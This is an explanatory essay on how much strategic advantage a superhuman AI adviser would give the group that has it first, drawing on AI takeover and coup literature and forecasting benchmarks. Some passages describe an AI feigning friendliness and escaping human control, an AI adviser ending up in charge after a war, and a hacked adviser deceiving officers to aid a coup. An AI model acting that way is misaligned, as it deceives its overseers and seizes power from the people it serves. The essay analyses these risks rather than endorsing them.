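# How much strategic advantage AI advice would give the group that has it first

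## What the question asks

Competing groups have always looked for good advice. Governments keep planning staffs, and political parties hire campaign managers. If an AI system gave better strategic advice than any human, the first group to have it would get better advice than its rivals. Writers on AI disagree widely about how much that would help.

Suppose two political parties in the same country each have a budget of $50 million, four hundred staff and the loyalty of about half the voters, with an election due in December. On 1 January, party A gets an AI that is better at strategy than any living campaign manager, minister or general. Party B gets the same system a year later. During that year, A's chair can ask the AI anything: which districts to give up, what to offer a small coalition partner, whether to answer a rumour. The AI has no money and can act only through what A's people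 do after reading its answers. A will probably do better than it would have without the AI. The question is how much better, and how much of the gain will last once B has the system too. The same question arises for two companies competing for a market and, with far higher stakes, for two governments.

### The basic terms

Most of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain. An AI strategist is an AI system that advises on how to reach long-term goals against rivals, at least as well as the best human advisers. Any AGI could do this job, but an AI strategist might not be an AGI, because it might be very bad at other things, such as chemistry.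 The leader is the group with the most capable AI strategist at a given time, and a decision-maker is an individual who decides for that group.

Strategic advantage means how much AI advice raises a group's chance of getting its way against rivals, compared with having only the advice its rivals have. Suppose A and B would each win half the time with equally good advice. If the AI raises A's chance to 60 percent, A's strategic advantage is ten percentage points.

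The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) distinguishes having such an advantage from using it to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. It is hard to say whether anyone has ever had a decisive strategic advantage. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the United States had one while it was briefly the only country with atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

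The advantage would have to be very large. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a sceptical view to the same post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that nobody needs to outproduce the whole world, because controlling a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A party or a company would need a smaller advantage still, because "all rivals" would mean only the rivals in its own field.

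### Advice and what people mix with it

Bostrom lists six abilities that could make an AI powerful, and calls them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of that chapter, gives them as follows:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and steering what people do
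- hacking
- technology research, for creating military force or surveillance, among other things
- economic productivity

An AI strategist supplies strategizing, one of six abilities that each count as a superpower only if they substantially exceed what the rest of civilisation can do combined. Arguments about AI and power often rely on several of these abilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the advantage comes from the advice.

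Weapons and hacking are the capabilities most often added to this question, though neither is advice. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts superhuman hacking and a military advantage that would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the relevant passages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list new kinds of weapons and much better strategic decision-making as separate examples of what could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. An AI strategist might tell a government which weapon to fund, but engineers would still have to design it and factories would have to build it.

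AI can also do an organisation's work, which is different from advising it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a team trying to find a faster way of factoring large numbers. Each expert might cost $20,000 a month, and a very efficient team might produce one promising new idea a year. An attempt by an AI system costs so little that the system is worth running even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of the team's odds. On this view, strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce trained people and more on computing power. A group could gain this advantage through the volume of work it does, while still choosing its goals and plans as badly as before. Something like this split between doing the work and planning it already exists at OpenAI. Its coding agents took on more of the company's research work between January and August 2026, but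 high-level planning "remained rare", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Party A has the reverse arrangement, in which the AI helps with the planning and four hundred people still knock on doors.

The question about advice is whether a group of people achieves its goals, whereas in an AI takeover the AI achieves its own. In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's chapter, an AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, escapes human control if it needs to, and finally carries out the plan in the open. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in a comment on Grace's post that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them and somehow in charge when the war is over. A group that follows its adviser blindly has a strategic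 advantage only if the adviser is working towards the group's goals.

### Why only the difference counts

Suppose party B had got its AI on the same day as party A. Both would campaign better than any party before them, but each could still expect to win half the time, so the advice would give neither a strategic advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI capability in numbered levels. People who want their country to race towards AGI seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N − 1. It is at least as plausible that no single step is decisive. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Grace adds that even extreme capability need not give anyone an advantage. Copies of one AI might together outdo humanity, but the copies do not act as a unit if different parties control them.

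Excellent AI advice could change outcomes even if everyone had it. Two governments might both see that they would lose more from a war than they could gain, and both be better off as a result. The advice could also help one side more than the other because their situations differ. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take. If he is right, equal AI on both sides would favour whichever side was defending.

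A gap in ability also does not translate directly into a gap in power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since mice do perfectly well with much smaller brains than elephants.

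### Two answers

One possible answer is that the advantage would be enormous. On this view, AI strategists could be so much more numerous, faster and more skilled than human advisers that the group with them would win one contest after another, using the gains from each to help win the next. A lead of months might then decide the competition before anyone caught up.

The "modest" answer is that the group with the best AI adviser would win somewhat more often, until its rivals had one nearly as good. On this view, the outcome of any contest depends in large part on chance, hidden facts and how opponents adapt, and even a perfect plan needs people and money to carry it out.

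Aschenbrenner comes close to the "enormous" answer when he writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and so do Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who write of a state gaining a "strategic monopoly" through AI. But Aschenbrenner, at least, has weapons and hacking in mind as well as judgement. The "enormous" answer is harder to defend for advice alone. Weisiger gives the "modest" answer for war. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time, because adversaries learn to be unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that the French and British generals might have seen through in time. An AGI might have picked out the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reach a similar conclusion from the limits of long-range prediction.

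What governments believe about the size of this advantage matters even if they are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and others who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. It still warns that a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and cites American conduct in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. Weisiger likewise thinks that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

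Between the two answers lie seven factors, which follow the path from a piece of advice to a change in who gets their way:

1. Headroom is the room for improvement between the best human decisions and the best decisions possible. Superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts on world events, give an idea of the human end of that range. At the other end is irreducible error, the part of forecasting error that no forecaster can remove, because the outcome depends on chance or on facts nobody can know.
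2. Opponents think back. What an AI strategist can gain from them depends partly on their exploitability, which is how much a player loses, compared with unbeatable play, to an opponent who makes the best possible reply.
3. Many plans work only if voters, allies or officials come round to them, so persuasion matters, and people can refuse.
4. Uptake is the share of good advice that a decision-maker accepts and an organisation carries out. If A's chair ignores the AI, the first three factors count for nothing.
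5. Advice acts on resources. A contest function, a formula that turns each side's effective strength into its chance of winning, is one way to work out what better use of the same money and staff is worth.
6. The lead is how far the leader's AI is ahead. It can be a length of time (the months until a rival matches it) or a gap in capability on a given day. It lasts longer under exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI.
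7. Rivals and institutions respond. They can form coalitions or change the rules, and they can turn to strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's successful strategy so that it keeps no lasting edge over others with the same means.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems already do work that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly twelve hours. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly all of the test's tasks, and stronger models have come out since. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens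 Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI had proved that hypothesis by October and that human experts have since worked through the proof. The Riemann hypothesis itself was proved on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and how independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. Laboratories also have stronger models than the public can use. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its deployment and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published these observations, which date from 23 September, on 9 November.

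Strategic skill is harder to measure than any of this. A computer can check a proof or run a program, and developers can train a model on thousands of such results. That kind of training is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to see, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. The METR update behind that article, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2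 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A test of strategy would be even harder to run. An election plan or a trade policy produces one result, months or years later, that also depends on luck and the other side's choices, and nobody can repeat the events with a different adviser. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish even for hard-to-verify research tasks, which usually have no opponent trying to make the plan fail.

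## Why the advantage might be enormous

No group has yet had a superhuman strategic adviser, so there is no direct evidence of how large the advantage would be. People who expect it to be enormous point to how much thinking an AI company could soon have its AIs do, and to cases in history in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions.

### Numbers, speed and skill

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in strategic planning, among other fields, and argues that such AI workers would be numerous, fast and highly skilled. The calculation for 2030 goes like this:

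- One AI project can afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does.
- Each copy works all 8,760 hours in a year. The average American worker works about 1,800, so a copy puts in almost five times as many hours.
- Five times 1 to 10 billion gives the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers, in a world of about 8 billion people.

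A note in the same report gives a much wider range, from 5 million to 50 billion copies. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, and estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary by the same factor, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A company with 10²³ operations per second available could run 10 billion copies if the lowest estimate is right, but only a million if the highest is. It could run a billion or more only if the power needed is near the low end of the estimates.

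Even 5 million would be a lot of strategists. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development, according to an estimate Forethought cites, and far fewer work in any single field. The report therefore concludes that AI could put orders of magnitude more labour into strategic planning than the whole world does today.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions. AI has to become as efficient as the brain by 2030. The company has to use its computing power to run copies that plan, though it could also train better models with it or sell it to customers. And a billion copies have to achieve something like a billion times as much as one, which may be roughly true for answering customers' emails but is much less obvious for deciding whether to call an early election.

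Copies could also think faster than people. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does 30 working days of thinking in a day, or 300 at a hundred times human speed. But a company cannot multiply this speedup by the number of copies it could run at human speed, because running each copy faster uses computing power that could run more copies. Speed matters most when a decision cannot wait. If a scandal breaks at breakfast and both parties have to respond by the evening news, party A could give its answer weeks of thought, while party B's staff would have only the day.

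As for skill, Forethought points to how much text AI systems are trained on. Someone who took in ten words or word fragments a second for 30 years would get through about 10 billion, while Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion. The report also cites research in which workers three standard deviations above the median (roughly the best one in a thousand) were 25 times as productive as the median worker. If every AI copy were that good, the effective workforce would grow by another factor of ten or more.

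In AXRP's *46*, a podcast interview from August 2025, however, Davidson said he expected AI to learn strategic planning somewhat later than coding and mathematics. A model has read a great deal of history, but that does not make it a good strategist, because the lessons about what works are only implicit in what it has read. Developers might have to extract those lessons deliberately, or let AI practise in simple artificial settings and then in the real world.

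### What a strategist could do with so many workers

Human strategists have limited attention. Party A's chair might study the twenty closest districts in detail and use rules of thumb for the rest. If there are 300 districts and A assigns the equivalent of 1,000 full-time analysts to each, it needs 300,000 workers, which is 6 percent of the lowest estimate above and less than a hundredth of a percent of 5 billion. These analysts could read every local newspaper and compare everything B's candidates have promised to different audiences. A might get far fewer analysts because it would have to pay for them out of its $50 million, but a government with its own AI project would not have that problem.

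AI could give the law the same attention. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and that AI could search constitutional safeguards for weak points. It could read every statute and ruling with one aim in mind, which a legal department cannot do.

An AI could also rehearse plans. Governments and armies use war games to test a plan against opposition while they can still change it, but the games are slow to arrange and take up senior people's time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Copies of an AI could play through the same crisis thousands of times overnight, with some acting as the rival's cabinet. How much the leader would learn from this depends on how closely the simulated cabinet resembles the real one.

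Small improvements in many places can add up to a large one. Suppose A and B compete in 25 separate contests, such as by-elections or committee votes, and whichever wins the majority gets its way. If better advice raises A's chance in each contest from 50 to 60 percent, its chance of winning at least 13 rises from 50 to about 85 percent. With 101 contests, its chance of winning a majority would be about 98 percent. These figures assume the contests are independent. In a general election, a recession can swing every district at once, so a small edge in each district raises A's chance of winning a majority by much less.

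AI advice would also make secrecy easier. A large plan normally needs a large staff, and any of them may object or talk to a journalist. Forethought makes this point about private armies, which nobody can build today without many people noticing. A decision-maker who plans with an AI needs no planning staff, so the plan can stay secret until A's four hundred people have to start carrying it out.

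Forethought combines several of these advantages in a short story about a head of state with exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide victories. He prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature. Only part of the story supports the claim about strategy, because surveillance and cyberattacks are not advice.

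Davidson is more cautious about advice alone. When the AXRP interviewer asked whether exclusive access to very good planning would be enough for such a coup, he said this was "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use of the advice would be to get AI systems loyal to the head of state into the army and the government. But a president could try that without a brilliant adviser, and Davidson himself said it is quite an obvious strategy for a president to simply insist that military robots obey him.

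### Strategically superhuman agents

Some writers on AI risk call an AI agent strategically superhuman if it outperforms the best human teams at real-world strategic action, the kind at which outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen excel. This standard is stricter than one for planning alone, because better plans don't guarantee better results. The agent must also carry its plans out, so whether it meets the standard depends on its situation. A brilliant planner would fail if it were confined to a simulation with no connection to the outside world, or if it ran on a laptop and had no money to spend.

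An AI strategist that only gives advice cannot meet this standard alone, but it and the group it advises might meet it together. The standard also rises over time. Once the best human teams have good AI advisers, an agent has to beat those teams, and it might never do so, however capable it becomes.

*AI 2027* describes an AI that becomes this powerful. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. In January 2027, its system Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its judgement about what to study only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. By November, in the ending where the race between the United States and China continues, Agent-5 advises OpenBrain's leaders and American officials, and its political skill is far beyond any human's. Agent-5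 keeps the race going even though China's leader is willing to make large sacrifices to end it.

A later story by Alex Kastner goes further with the same fictional AI, Agent-5, which helps someone with almost no chance of winning political power become the clear favourite, mostly through persuasion. An earlier draft had a military coup, but Kastner decided that an AI able to defeat the army could probably manage something less heavy-handed. He also suggests that the AI might not need superhuman political skill. It might be enough to match the best humans and have other advantages, such as knowing in detail what everyone involved wants and knows.

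These stories show how an adviser could gain so much influence, but the writers chose how skilled to make it, so the outcome is not evidence that such skill is possible. The size of the lead is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps OpenBrain in the lead but puts two strong rivals only one month behind it, because several companies were close together at the start of 2026. In that case, OpenBrain's rivals would soon have advisers nearly as good as Agent-5.

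### Small forces that conquered empires

Even with the best adviser, a group has far less money and far fewer people than the rest of the world. Christiano treats this as the main obstacle when he estimates that a team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues that small forces have overcome this disadvantage before.

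Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. On the way there Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he surprised it, defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 a revolt forced him out of the city with heavy losses. He took shelter with the Tlaxcalans and launched a general uprising with them. By the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

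Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire, which was larger still, with 168 soldiers in 1532. The empire was in the middle of a civil war and a plague. Pizarro approached the emperor with a promise of peace, ambushed his retinue, and gave orders through him for months. Later he murdered the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals, and ruled through puppets.

In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize strategic harbours around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. By 1513 he had done it, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

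Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. Suppose Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy. They could tell which promises they could safely break and how to win local allies, because they had experience of conquest that their victims lacked. Portugal had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example. An AI would have no such experience, but greater intelligence might give it the same benefit.

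If Kokotajlo is right, a group needs to be better than its opponents at turning other people's resources against each other, rather than to have more resources than everyone else combined. The conquistadors were only somewhat better at this than their opponents.

*Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh that Davidson described on AXRP, argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that they have already won. They may seize a radio station, or tell a meeting of senior officers that everyone there has agreed to the coup and then wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of the army can succeed in this way, even if most of the rest would rather keep the old government. Good advice could help plotters a great deal, because one well-timed announcement can decide what a whole army does.

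### Disease, allies and weapons

The most common objection to the conquistador argument is that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck after the Spaniards had killed the Aztec emperor and fled the city, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that Cortés still had to fight a gigantic army at the end. Afonso had no help from plague. The reply is weaker for Peru, where the plague had arrived before Pizarro. Kokotajlo suspects that disease helped mainly by causing chaos, which would mean that a small group with a moderate advantage can dominate a large region in chaotic times. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since been reading history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

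Another objection is that the conquerors' armies were not small. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that many local rebels joined the Spaniards, who made up only about 1 percent of their side at Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too, as in the world war he imagined, where an AI advises one faction. The allies make the example more relevant to AI advice, since recruiting 80,000 soldiers through diplomacy is what a good strategist should be able to do. But Cortés did not create the resentment he used, and he would have found far fewer willing allies in a united empire.

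Weapons are harder to set aside as an explanation for the conquests. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced horses, steel armour or guns, and the Portuguese had better ships than their enemies. Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI could then take over without one. That may be true of AI takeover, but if weapons and ships explain the conquests, then the conquests are not evidence of what better strategic advice can do. The invaders had better equipment in all three cases, so we can't tell how far strategy alone would have taken them.

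The victims were also taken by surprise. The Inca emperor let Pizarro come close because he badly misjudged what Pizarro was willing to do. In the discussion of Grace's post, Christiano wrote that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared. He added that he would be quite surprised if this were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities change rapidly.

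A reader of Kokotajlo asked why such takeovers are so rare today, when many countries have internal conflicts that a small, capable organisation could exploit. The reader suggested that a leading power might punish the attempt, that powerful people may not want the risk, and that there may be too little to gain. An AI strategist's cleverness alone would not remove any of these obstacles, but it might find ways around some of them.

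### Where more thinking stops helping

Forethought acknowledges in an appendix that it is unclear how large AI's advantage over humans would be in areas like strategy. In technology research, one can picture superhuman ability as a huge number of experts working very fast. Adding people seems to help less in strategy, so that picture is little help in judging what a superhuman strategist could do.

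The returns from generating more plans can fall quickly. Suppose the quality of an AI's plans varies like people's height, with most near the average and very few far above it. The best of 100 plans will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 10,000 will be 3.9 better, and the best of a million 4.9. Going from 100 plans to a million takes 10,000 times as much work and does not quite double the gain. It also requires someone who can tell which plan is best. A more skilled planner would improve every plan, so the case for an enormous advantage depends more on the AI's skill than on the number of plans it produces, and nobody knows how to estimate that skill.

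The advantage from speed has limits too. In an example from *AI 2027*, human AI researchers would run out of improvements after 5 to 10 years, so AI that made progress 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days. A leader's AI might likewise take an afternoon to find the best plan that the available facts allow, and gain nothing by thinking for the rest of the month.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n advisers each estimate something, such as how many seats a party will lose, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. Averaging their answers then reduces the error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent advisers would. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging a billion copies reduces the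 error no more than averaging two independent advisers would, and with a correlation of 0.1, no more than averaging ten would. This limit matters a great deal for a single judgement on which the whole plan depends, but less for work that the copies can divide up, such as reading 300 local newspapers. The leader could get a second opinion from other companies' models, but they would be less capable than its own.

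Dependence on one model also gives enemies a single target. Forethought describes an army in which most officers use the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. A few officers who want to overthrow the government hack the adviser, and every copy then tells its user that the coup already has broad support, so nobody seriously opposes it. With human advisers, the plotters would have had to win over or deceive each one separately.

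## How far better judgement can see ahead

The main argument that the advantage would be modest is that even the best forecaster can't predict social events far ahead. An AI strategist might be much better than a party's chair at judging how a scandal will affect next week's polls, but hardly better at judging who will be in government in ten years.

### Why skill pays less over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with software or a bridge design. The leaders of companies and countries pursue long-term goals, and nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may process information far better than people do, but they expect most of its value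 to come from short-term work, and think a company would gain much more from AI engineers than from an AI chief executive.

Their reason is that sophisticated forecasting methods lose their advantage over longer horizons. For events in the near future, a sophisticated method can beat a simple one by a wide margin. As the horizon lengthens, everyone's error rises, until even the best method does no better than a rule of thumb such as "things will go as they usually do". Computer weather models, for example, are excellent for tomorrow, but within weeks they are no better than the average for the season. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, advises people to spend their effort on questions of middling difficulty, because a rule of thumb is enough for easy questions and no amount of statistics beats guessing on the hardest ones.

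Weather is hard to predict far ahead because small errors grow. Suppose that an error in what an adviser knows about the voters doubles every month. Starting information a thousand times as accurate would keep the adviser's forecasts useful for only about ten months longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Information a million times as accurate would add twenty months. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in politics, or whether they grow so regularly, and Barak and Edelman say they use the word "chaotic" loosely. But on these made-up figures, ten more months would help party A a great deal, because its election is less than a year away, and would barely help a government planning for 2050.

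Long horizons also make strategy harder to learn. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If one action in ten leads to a dead end and the reward comes only after 50 actions, the AI reaches the reward about once in 200 attempts. A chess program can still learn this way because it can start again as often as it likes, but a political party cannot rerun an election.

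Barak and Edelman claim only that brilliant long-range plans are unlikely to give AI a strong advantage. One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one such plan that works, but this would require them to show that no such plan exists, which is more than they claim. A better objection is that some distant events are easier to predict than near ones. A statistician can estimate the number of pensioners in 2046 more reliably than the result of next month's by-election. Barak and Edelman also compare an AI that plans for the long term with people who already have excellent AI tools for short-term work. If party B has much weaker tools during the year that A is ahead, A will also gain in short-term work, where they agree that skill gives an advantage.

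### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent on tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above average. They cite research by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman find it hard to believe that firms would pay chief executives so much and still choose them badly, though cleverer ones might do better.

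This is weak evidence about an AI strategist. The scores show only who gets the job, which depends on ambition and connections as well as ability, and some of the cleverest people may prefer medicine. Doctors also score far less than three standard deviations above average, and nobody concludes that ability matters little in medicine. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. Ability may matter more when there is more to decide, or large firms may have a better choice of candidates.

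The bigger problem is that everyone in the data is human. The gap between the average doctor and the average head of a large firm is about a third of a standard deviation. Even if a gap of that size doesn't affect how well someone runs a company, we can't infer much from that about an adviser that reads every local newspaper in the country every morning.

### How much error nobody can remove

An AI strategist can see further ahead than people only if human forecasts can be improved on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology, doubt that there is much room for improvement. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they write that irreducible error is high in fields such as forecasting and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully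 outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The usual measure of forecasting error is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose A's adviser gives a 70 percent chance that a small party will leave the government by June. If the party leaves, the adviser scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

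Now suppose that 70 percent is exactly right and that nobody could find out anything more. Over many such cases, the adviser's squared error will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. All of this error is irreducible, so no forecaster can do better. A rival who says 60 percent each time is off by ten percentage points but will average 0.22, only 0.01 worse. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the best human forecasters are already about as close to the lowest possible error as this rival, and perfect judgement would improve on them very little.

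Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a study he co-wrote in 2010, which Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) discusses. The study compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The markets were only 3 percent better at predicting sports results and 6 percent better at predicting box office revenue. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could predict.

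Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50 percent. On the mostly geopolitical questions in his comparison from the forecasting website Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13. Their score is therefore about 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so any AI could improve on theirs by at most 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that remaining error is irreducible.

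Some forecasting error may come from lack of time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) says that human forecasters often fall back on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's AI read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Errors that people make because they can't do this kind of research are reducible.

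### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, Cassi AI's, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). On the prediction-market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

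This was earlier than most forecasters had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

However, the human score comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering newer questions ever since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

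Metaculus runs a fresher contest. In each tournament, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus combines the answers on each side into a team forecast. The bots cannot see what the professionals say. The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome 55 percent and giving it 45. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

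| Tournament | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better than the bots. A year earlier, Metaculus found a lead that luck would produce about once in 100,000 tournaments. People still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

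Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their estimates as news comes in, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy to answer from records. For example, "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" counts as a market question, but it is nothing like what a government would ask.

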